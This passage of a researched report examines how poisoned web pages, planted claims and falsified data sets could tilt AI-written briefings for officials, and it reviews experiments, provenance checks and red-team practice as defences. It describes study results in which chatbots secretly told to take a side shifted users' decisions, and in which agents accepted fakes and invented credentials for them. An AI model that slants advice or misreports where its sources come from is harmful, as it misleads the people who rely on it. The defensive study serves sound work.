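Attempts are easier to count on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected about 15,300 confirmed injection strings from public web pages and traced them to 363 distinct templates, a few of which accounted for much of the total. As with the research papers, many people seem to be copying the same few texts. The count does not show how many of the strings an AI read or followed.

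### The missing case of a tilted briefing

None of these reports confirms that a poisoned source tilted a briefing for a senior official or executive.

| Documents | How the text came to light | Effect on an AI | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut motion | Odd white space | None at the court, which used no AI on filings | None, apart from the sanction |
| Brazilian petitions | The courts' AI tool | The tool flagged the text | None reported, apart from the penalties |
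| Research preprints | Journalists and researchers looked for it | Little or none in tests | Unknown |
| ICML's own traps | ICML planted the text | Phrases appeared in 795 reviews | 497 papers rejected for rule-breaking |
| Tokenized-deposits report | Conversion to plain text | Unclear, with no clean copy tested | None reported |
| Phishing emails | A security company's analysis | None reported | None reported |

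The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that officials and executives are safe. Most of these documents were public, including the preprints, the bank report and the Connecticut motion, which 404 Media downloaded from the court's website. But a ministerial note and the emails it draws on stay inside the department. If the minister's office discovered that an importer had manipulated its software, it might well keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or protect the talks, and an intelligence agency would probably classify such a discovery.

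All of these cases also involve hidden text, which is suspicious as soon as someone finds it. But an official who later learned that the tile association's closure figure was false would probably blame a bad survey or the model. To confirm manipulation, she would need the exact sources and model version so that she could rerun the model without the association's paper. She would also need evidence that the association knew the figure was false and that the minister had relied on it.

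The lack of public reports may be only weak evidence that no briefings have been tilted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a source tilts a briefing, the office notices the error one time in five, traces a noticed error to the source one time in four, and makes a traced case public one time in five. The public would then hear of one tilted briefing in a hundred. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a single briefing had been tilted last year should lower that only to 49.7% after hearing nothing.

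The lack of public reports is better evidence against manipulation on a large scale. If 100 briefings were tilted and each had the same 1% chance of becoming public, the probability that at least one would is about 63%. But this assumes the cases are independent, and a department that never discloses such incidents could keep all 100 secret.

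## Experiments on whether slanted AI text changes decisions

Even if an importer's email did tilt the trade minister's note, she might have made the same decision without it. A real case can't settle this, because nobody sees what she would have decided after reading a clean note. Experiments can get closer by randomly giving some people slanted AI text and others a neutral text or none, then comparing what the groups think or choose. Most participants have been members of the public, not ministers or executives.

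### A mayor's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the task most like a minister's decision. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to play a mayor dividing leftover city funds among four services. Each participant proposed a split, received comments from a chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it and then submitted a final split. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed it to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

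The changes were largest when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of the participant's. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

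These figures compare each person's final budget with their first. People who talked to the neutral chatbot may also have changed their budgets, so a fairer test is whether the other groups' changes differed from theirs. Four of the eight changes did at the usual 5% significance level: education and veterans for the Democrats, and education and public safety for the Republicans. That is still a lot of change for a conversation that averaged five exchanges, though participants didn't have to defend their budgets to voters.

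The same people also discussed obscure political topics with the chatbot. On topics that liberals usually support, talking to the conservative chatbot instead of the neutral one roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift to the right among members of both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect on those topics than the neutral one, apparently because even the neutral one had moved people to the left.

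The three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques and differed mainly in emphasis. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. An official checking such a text for false statements might find none. But a briefing note is less persuasive than a chatbot in one respect, because it cannot respond to its reader. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget.

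### Accurate summaries with a slant

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of historical events instead of conversing with an AI. The summaries covered a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, and participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read one of three factually accurate accounts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, written with a liberal framing, a conservative framing or the model's default framing.

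Readers of the Wikipedia text averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), compared with 3.67 for readers of the liberal version and 3.36 for readers of the conservative version. Readers of the default version averaged 3.57, although nobody had asked the model for a slant. The conservative version had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative.

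Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Reading the liberal version made people's answers 0.28 standard deviations more liberal, on average, than reading Wikipedia did. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the liberal version would give a more liberal answer than a random Wikipedia reader about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

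Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found effects of similar size with mock search pages about disputed health issues. Their 2,004 participants saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or, in the control group, no summary. The summaries moved attitudes by 0.25 and 0.27 standard deviations in the expected directions. Summaries of harms also reduced support for related government policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but summaries of benefits had almost no effect on that support (0.04).

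A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation matters most when a decision is close. Suppose that the minister settles if her inclination to settle passes a threshold, and that this inclination varies along a bell curve. The shift would raise the chance of settling from 50% to 60% if she were evenly torn, but only from 10% to 15% if she strongly preferred to hold out. This assumes that a minister responds as the public does, which these experiments did not test.

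Summaries can also misrepresent how much people agree. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), 144 people read simulated online discussions with AI summaries. According to the description of that study in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the summaries led readers to see polarized discussions as balanced, and showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers conform more to the majority. A minister who reads an AI summary of a public consultation could face both problems, especially if one side has organized its supporters to respond.

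### Reading the originals as well

Wang and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for judging whether the original documents can correct a slanted summary. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how likely they were to buy each one for a friend. Participants saw the product description first, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers created summaries with the opposite verdict by reversing the claims about each product's features in Amazon's real summaries.

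The summaries changed people's judgments, negative ones more than positive ones. The order in which people read the summaries and reviews mattered most. Summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Reading the originals can largely undo a bad first impression, but that does not help a minister who reads only the summary. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them, so a department could not find out whether its summaries sway ministers just by asking them.

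### Officials who write with an assistant

A slanted assistant may influence the official who drafts a note for the minister. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

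*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, found the same in two experiments in which 2,582 people received biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggestions. That is more than twice the shift from Shu and colleagues' liberal summaries, but the figure comes from a news app's short digest and the two studies asked different questions.

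*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, gives a likely reason. The writers began to evaluate and expand on the assistant's ideas instead of searching their memories for their own. Similarly, when the official in the minister's office corrects a draft, she may fix every sentence she thinks is wrong without asking what she would have written herself.

### Wrong advice and experience with AI

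*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject good advice because software gave it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice labeled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

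People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more. That is plausible, but they could not assign people a background at random, so something else about the most experienced participants may explain the result. The figures also count every change of answer, including sensible changes after good advice.

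For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

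Military training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets also knew more about AI, did better in the practice rounds and took the test three years later. The researchers adjusted for the first two. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably measures distrust poorly, because it covers nearly every easier round with AI advice and so seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answers.

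The cadets' caution might not protect them from source poisoning. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is sensible when the danger is a bad system, but a well-tested briefing system can still read a false document, and its test record would then encourage the reader to trust the result.

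### Executives, judges and analysts

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. The forecasts of those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

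Nobody had slanted ChatGPT, so the experiment shows that ordinary AI answers can sway executives, but not that a manipulator could. The result about accuracy is also weaker than it looks, because everyone was forecasting the same stock, and the optimists would have been right if Nvidia had risen sharply that month. The rise in confidence is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the stock performed.

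The evidence on judges is mostly about human reasoning without AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists studies of confirmation bias, hindsight bias and anchoring in professional judges and jurors. Anchoring is when the first figure a person sees pulls later estimates toward it, and some of this research found signs of it in judges' actual decisions. Professional experience therefore doesn't remove the tendency that made early summaries influential in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but these studies did not test whether a slanted AI summary would change a ruling.

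Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that intelligence analysts are at risk too. In her June 2026 research note, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, she writes that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, or accept them uncritically when short of time. Pfaff thinks the influence starts before drafting begins, when software helps decide how to frame a problem and which options to consider. She recommends recording what the AI contributed, using several models and preserving formal ways to dissent.

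Pfaff's note is an expert's argument, and she did not measure how much weight analysts give to AI text. Fisher and colleagues' results make her worry about framing more credible, but analysts work under different conditions from people answering an online survey.

A minister differs from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make her easier or harder to sway. Knowing the subject may help her resist a slant. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries of benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the issue, though familiarity didn't clearly protect people against summaries of harms. Her staff also read the note before she does and may catch a slant. But *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which experts accepted a model's suggestions without much revision.

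A minister hears from colleagues and rivals as well as from her briefing system, which may help her, since the executives who talked to their peers did better than those who asked ChatGPT. Time pressure probably works against her. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The minister is also accountable for the result, while Wang and colleagues' participants earned $2.50 whatever they chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the software, but doesn't say by how much.

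### Warnings and labels

Warning people that AI can be biased did not reduce its influence in the 2026 study of writing assistants. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American, "and nothing helped." In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognized the bias, but the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less than those who didn't. They warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were slightly less affected, but that evidence is weak too.

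A more pointed warning did make ChatGPT less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Each discussed the view with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the economists' position. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had received no warning. It fell by 0.86 points among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party and seen a picture of OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side.

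The warning therefore removed 28% of the effect. People who read it kept listening, but they wrote more and argued more. A milder version of the partisan warning worked almost as well. Both versions reduced persuasion more than a message that mentioned bias but not which side was favored. This may be why the general warnings about writing assistants failed.

In this experiment, though, ChatGPT argued for the better-supported view, and the warning made people less likely to accept it. Readers who can't tell a poisoned note from a sound one will discount both. If every ministerial note carried a strong warning, ministers might resist a few false claims but also ignore many true ones.

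*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that disclosing AI authorship made no significant difference to how persuasive a message was. The 1,601 American participants read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average.

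Recording AI contributions, as Pfaff proposes, can still help investigators after a mistake. But the minister probably already knows that software wrote the first draft. She would learn more from a label saying that the closure figure came from the tile makers' own association.

### Citations that few people open

Citations let readers check an AI answer against its sources, but they can also make readers less inclined to check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even when the citations were random and unrelated to the answer. Citation laundering, in which good sources lend credibility to a bad one, may therefore work on readers who open none of the sources.

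People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found that some citations were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answers. Ding and colleagues did not randomly assign people to check, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Few readers seem to check the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on source links. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it. Officials who must put their names to a note may check more often than people searching the web. A department could measure this by logging how often its staff open the sources that its briefing system cites.

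### A second adviser

A minister could also ask for a second summary from another system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of how people combine advice from two AIs. The 69 participants made a numerical forecast about a municipal task, saw advice and then revised the forecast. When they had advice from both an organization's AI and a personal one, they gave some weight to each and about a third to their own first estimate.

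Suppose, for simplicity, that an official gives equal weight to her own estimate and to each summary she reads. She initially expects 10% of tile makers to close. If she reads only a poisoned summary that gives a figure of 50%, her estimate rises to 30%, the average of the two. Adding a clean summary that gives 10% lowers it to about 23%. But if the second summary also draws on the association's paper and gives 50%, her estimate rises to about 37%, and she may become more confident because the two summaries agree.

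In some rounds of the experiment, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice. Some did not try, and others tried but did not get it. An official on a deadline may also go without a second summary drawn from different sources unless the briefing system produces it automatically.

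## Tests of provenance checks on documents and data

A second summary helps only if it draws on different sources, and the official can't judge that without knowing where each document came from. *Provenance* is a record of where a document or data set came from and how people have changed it. With good provenance, she could see that three trade papers had reprinted one press release, or that an email supposedly from the embassy came from someone else. But she already knows that the tile makers' association wrote the paper with the closure figure, and that doesn't tell her whether half the industry will close.

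Provenance checks should therefore help most against copies, impostors and altered versions of genuine material. The most direct test of this used data sets, in which readers can rarely spot a falsified number by eye.

### A falsified copy of a real data set

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when someone downloads a public data set, falsifies it and uploads it where AI agents may find it. They call this *indirect data poisoning*. It is a kind of planted claim, since the files contain no instructions to the model. The researchers knew of no real case. A trade department would face the same problem if its system looked up tile imports and found an altered copy of the customs figures.

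The researchers chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, the race of drivers stopped by Philadelphia police, the safety of driverless cars in California, and whether using generative AI reduces people's motivation in later tasks. For each topic, they made two falsified versions of real data, one contradicting the original finding and one exaggerating it. The real Philadelphia data, for example, ended in mid-2018, but the falsified versions continued to the end of 2024, so they looked more up to date. Every falsified version came with a description that argued for the false finding.

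To keep the fakes off the public internet, the researchers stored them in private repositories on four data-sharing sites and changed the sites' replies so that the repositories looked public to the agents. One researcher made the fakes, and another separately wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a data set.

The three agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received three requests per topic, ranging from a single neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. Each agent ran every request five times on each of two falsified versions, for a total of 450 runs.

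The agents retrieved the falsified data in 84.22% of the runs. The false finding reached the final report without a caveat in 49.56% of the runs, and with a caveat or some doubt about the data in another 9.78%. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest error.

| Agent | False finding, no caveat | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |
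| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |

Falsified data worked about equally well in both directions. The topic mattered more, with success rates ranging from 35.6% for driverless cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. The researchers suggest that agents had weaker expectations about motivation, a new and disputed question, while some requests about driverless cars included a warning that the available figures were hard to compare.

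Asking for critical analysis also helped. The agents drew the false conclusion in 61.33% of runs with the shortest request and 26.67% with the most critical one. But they did not become reliably better at recognizing a fake; more often, they failed to find the data or dropped it as unsuitable for the analysis.

The 49.56% figure probably overstates how often such an attack would succeed on the open internet. The researchers told the agents to search the four sites with a purpose-built tool before looking elsewhere. They reply that the tool returned many data sets, from which the agents had to choose, and that in spot checks the agents looked for data without being told to use the tool. The spot checks don't show that the agents would have found the false data on their own. The figure also includes runs in which false statistics got into the work but the attacker's intended conclusion did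 not.

### Fakes that discredit the original

In some runs, an agent retrieved both the real data and the altered copy. Comparing them should have exposed the fake, but sometimes the agent questioned the methods behind the real data and accepted the altered copy, based on a claim in the copy's description that the original was flawed.

Agents also gave the fakes credentials that nobody had claimed for them. One reported that a falsified data set was pre-registered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans before collecting data. Another reported that a peer-reviewed paper cited the fake, when the paper cited the original. Gyevnár and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how often such errors occurred. Even a few would matter to an official who relies on her briefing system to describe its sources, because she would trust a pre-registered study more than an anonymous upload.

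### A skeptical persona and a five-part audit

The researchers then tested two defenses in another 450 runs, using the shortest requests, which had been the easiest to exploit. A third of the runs had no defense. In another third, the agent's standing instructions described it as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. In the remaining runs, the agent had this persona and also had to audit each data set with five checks:

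- Do credible publications use the data set?
- Do its downloads, stars and citations suggest that people trust it?
- Do simple statistics, such as its averages and ranges, look odd?
- Is it consistent with other data sets on the same subject?
- Could someone have manipulated it on purpose?

The agent ran the checks separately and combined the results into a risk rating.

| Outcome | No defense | Persona | Persona and audit |
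|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the falsified data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False finding appeared, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The false finding appeared without a caveat in 16.67% of runs with the persona and in none with the audit. That is a very good result for a defense made only of written instructions. The audit also lets agents keep using open repositories, unlike blocking whole websites.

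The agents still used the falsified data in 40% of the audited runs. They usually then flagged the data or left out the false results, but in 13 of the 150 runs they included the false finding with a caveat. A later summary might omit the caveat, as the minister's note omitted the tile association's response rate.

Even if the 150 audited runs were independent, a true failure rate of about 2% could still have produced no failures. The runs repeated 30 combinations of agent, topic and falsified version five times each, so the uncertainty is greater. The audit also had a small drawback, because in three cases it advised against using genuine data that contained statistical oddities.

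Inconsistency with other data sets best predicted a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies such as impossible values. A worse score on consistency multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648, compared with 145 for anomalies and about 30 each for publications and popularity. The exact figures mean little, because ratios that large usually mean that two things went together almost every time. The ratios also compare the agents' scores on each check with the agents' own overall rating, so they show which checks the agents gave most weight to. Measuring how many fakes each check could catch by itself would take another experiment.

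An attacker who knew about the audit might do better. The fakes in this study were simple and easy to make, and their maker did not try to get them past these checks. An owner can easily inflate a data set's apparent popularity, since three of the four sites count the owner's own downloads. Gyevnár and colleagues expect more capable adversaries to combine several attacks, which might require stronger defenses. Comparison with other data sets should be harder to defeat if the attacker cannot alter them, but in a data void there may be none to compare.

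Using several agents could help detect fakes. The three agents often disagreed about which runs contained a fake, so counting a run as flagged if any of them objected raised detection by 41 percentage points with the persona and by 19 with the audit. This rule would presumably also produce more false alarms. A second AI can be useful even when it reads the same bad source, if someone asks it to check.

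### What a content credential proves

The audit has to guess at a data set's history from outward signs. If the original publisher signs its files, software can detect an altered copy directly. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, publishes a technical standard for doing this, called Content Credentials. Suppose the tile association used it to sign its paper. As C2PA (2025) describes the system, the process would go roughly like this:

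1. The association's software calculates a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The software adds statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. Every credential must include the hash and a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited."
3. It bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret digital key. A certificate from a recognized authority links that key to the association, much as certificates identify secure websites.
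4. A separate service can add a time stamp to prove that the signed file existed at that moment.
5. The trade department's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

If every check succeeds, the official knows that someone with the association's key signed this exact file. She still cannot be sure that the paper's figures, or even its recorded history, are true. C2PA emphasizes that a credential shows only that the record is intact and that its signer is on the trusted list.

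If RWA.io had signed its report for bankers, anyone could have checked whether the hidden text was already in the signed file or had been added later, which could have helped to establish responsibility. But a signature would not have removed the hidden text, and it would have been just as valid on a file that contained it.

Credentials would be more useful against the falsified data sets. If the original researchers had signed their data, an altered copy could not have carried their valid signature. The agent would still have to look for the signature and treat its absence as suspicious. That is a poor rule while most genuine data sets are unsigned, because it would flag them too.

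### What copying and summarizing remove

The hash covers a whole file, so if the official pastes one paragraph of the association's paper into her request, the paragraph either arrives without the credential or no longer matches it. A summary has an even weaker link to the signed file, because the model writes new sentences that nobody at the association signed.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard can encode a credential as invisible characters in plain text, so that the credential stays with the text when somebody copies it. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent writing. They suspect that the design was encouraged by the EU's AI Act, which requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks to generated text. C2PA reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible,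 according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements it.

Invisible credentials also conflict with a sensible defense against hidden instructions. Gibney recommends passing a model only the text a person can see, which removes the credential along with any hidden instruction. A department that does this would need its software to check the credential and store the result separately before removing the hidden text.

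*Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British agencies, describes a more durable credential for pictures, sound and video. It adds a watermark and a searchable fingerprint so that software can recover the credential if it is lost. That would not help with a closure figure that a model has restated in different words.

A briefing system could instead sign its own note and list the documents behind it. Under the standard, a credential can name a file's "ingredients" and record whether each one's own credential was valid. The minister's staff could then see that the association's signed paper went into the note, but they would still have to compare the note with the paper to find out whether the model had summarized it fairly.

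### Adoption and official advice

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. This is C2PA's own count of participants, not signed documents. The announcement mainly describes photos, videos and other media. It does not show how many of the 140 items in the trade department's search would carry a credential, and the number may well be zero. In late 2025, C2PA started a program to certify that products handle credentials correctly.

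Governments have begun to recommend provenance measures for AI. Joint guidance from May 2025, published in Australia by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), covers data that AI systems use in training and operation, and recommends using digital signatures and tracking where data came from. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises organizations to take data only from trusted and, where feasible, authoritative sources, to log every change in a signed record that nobody can later edit, and to add content credentials to media and documents.

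The advice about trusted sources is hard for a trade department to follow, because its job includes reading what lobbyists and foreign governments send. It could still record where each document came from. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how an organization can build a verifiable history of what it puts online. Publishers have to act as well as the department, because it can verify signatures only on material they have signed.

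### Tracing an answer to its passages

Suppose the minister's note contains a figure that looks wrong, and the official wants to know which of the 22 items it came from. She could rerun the request 22 times, leaving out a different item each time. This can fail if two items contain the figure, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, developed a faster method called TRACE that looks inside the model. It measures how much each token in a retrieved passage influences the model's readiness to begin an answer with the words "Yes, the answer is:". In mathematical terms, the influence of token *i* is

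‖∇<sub>x<sub>i</sub></sub> log P(y | x)‖

where *x* is the text in the form of embeddings, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of that token and *y* is the fixed opening. The formula gives the rate at which the log-probability of the opening changes when the token's embedding shifts slightly.

TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in several passages. Then it repeats the measurement with each of these phrases in place of the fixed opening. If influential words again recur across passages, it raises an alarm. The method assumes that passages written to promote the same false answer tend to share the words that most influence the model.

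The researchers tested TRACE on the false texts from *PoisonedRAG*, five for each question. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three small models. In 81% of the attacks, it identified at least part of the answer the attacker wanted. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 8%.

Those error rates are too high for TRACE to block answers by itself. If 10 of every 1,000 questions involved poisoned sources, the balanced setting would produce about nine correct alarms and 130 false ones. Chen and colleagues recommend using TRACE only to select cases for closer checking.

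TRACE also has the same basic weakness as a vote across sources, because it detects agreement and honest sources agree too. The researchers collected 17 questions whose right answer was supported by at least three genuine passages, and TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of the tests on them. It is likely to miss a false claim that appears in only one document, as in the minister's case, where the closure figure appears only in the association's paper.

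The tests used short factual questions, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a page of advice. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a department does not get when it uses a commercial model through the maker's service.

An earlier method, RAGForensics, is closer to what the official wants. It starts from an answer someone already doubts and uses a model to identify the passages responsible for it. TRACE detected more attacks in most of the researchers' comparisons and was faster. On one model and question set, it took 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 for RAGForensics. But the researchers used TRACE's most sensitive setting and compared only detection and speed, not false alarms. Neither method identifies who wrote a passage or why, so the official would still need a record of where each passage came from.

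### The sourcing rules for US intelligence

US intelligence analysts have to keep such records under Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive in 2015. It covers designated types of finished assessments that an agency sends to outside readers.

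Analysts must add a numbered citation whenever a judgment depends on a source, and should cite the most original source available. They must also describe anything about the source that bears on the judgment. This *source descriptor* may cover the source's expertise, access, motivation and possible bias, as well as "possible denial and deception," which means attempts to hide the truth or plant falsehoods. Analysts therefore had instructions to consider something very like source poisoning years before they had language models.

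It also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which confirm or contradict one another. For the tile dispute, this could be a single sentence that would tell the minister more than a link to page 7: "The closure estimate rests on one survey, by an association that wants a settlement, and a third of its members replied."

A companion standard issued in December 2024 extends the rules to AI. According to Pangea Research's guide to the standard, analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge its output. When data come through a supplier, the citation should also name the original owner and describe any changes. To cite one of the falsified data sets this way, an analyst would at least have had to ask who uploaded it and why it differed from the original.

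The table compares the US rules with what a page citation like DBT Assist's records.

| What the US rules ask for | Does a page citation record it? |
|---|---|
| The source's author, title and date | Usually |
| The most original source | Only if the system looked for it |
| Motivation, bias or possible deception | No |
| Which sources matter most, agree or conflict | No |
| A saved copy of a source that may change | No |
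| The AI tool and how the analyst used it | No |

A developer could tell a briefing system to fill in the missing entries, but the system might take them from the document it is checking. In Gyevnár and colleagues' study, agents believed one fake's account of the original's flaws and credited another fake with a pre-registration it never had. A descriptor is more reliable if a person writes it, or if the system takes it from a register that the document's author cannot edit. The directive also sets out rules rather than reporting an experiment, and it gives no figures on how often descriptors have stopped a deception.

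When analysts have no time to add full sourcing, the rules let them send an assessment without it and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That would be far too late for an official with a call at ten o'clock, but it would help the next official who found the note in the files.

Analysts must also keep a copy of any cited source that may change or disappear, such as a web page, usually for at least a year. A department that did the same, and also recorded the model version and the request, could rerun a suspicious briefing for as long as the maker still offered that version.

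## Red-team exercises on briefing systems

The records that let a department rerun a suspicious briefing also let it test the system before anyone attacks it. In *red-teaming*, an authorized team plays the adversary to find weaknesses. In the trade department, the team would plant a false claim in a copy of the minister's sources, request the usual one-page note, and see whether the claim appeared in the note and whether anyone in her office caught it. Most of these steps have been used in published tests, although the largest of those tests checked for stolen data and unwanted actions, not bad advice.

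### Permission, an isolated copy and a harmless falsehood

The red team first needs written authorization from someone responsible for the minister's office. The authorization should name the system, the testers, the dates, the sources they may alter and a person who can stop the exercise. Without it, an official who finds a doctored paper can't tell whether it is part of a test or an attack.

Next the team lists every route by which outside text reaches the system, as OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends. Here the routes are emails, submitted papers, web pages and the price feed. For each route, the team records what the imagined outsider can do and what he knows. Luo and colleagues, for example, distinguish between people who can publish their own page, people who can edit an existing popular page, and people who can insert entries directly into search results. They argue that success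 rates from different studies can be compared only if each study states what the attacker knew.

The test runs on an isolated copy of the sources, with outgoing email switched off. To test a web page, the team saves a set of real search results and adds the altered page to it, much as the academic studies of planted claims did. This keeps false content off the live web. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) made the same choice in *SafeSearch* because manipulating real search rankings could harm other people who use them. The finished notes also have to stay in the isolated copy, or next week's search may find one in the department's files.

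The planted conclusion should be false, easy to recognize and harmless if a test note leaks. The closure figure would be a poor choice because somebody might act on it. An invented dispute over roof slates between two fictional countries would be safer, but it would test the system only in a data void, since no genuine source could contradict it. A better exercise would also include some trivial invented claims about real, well-covered subjects.

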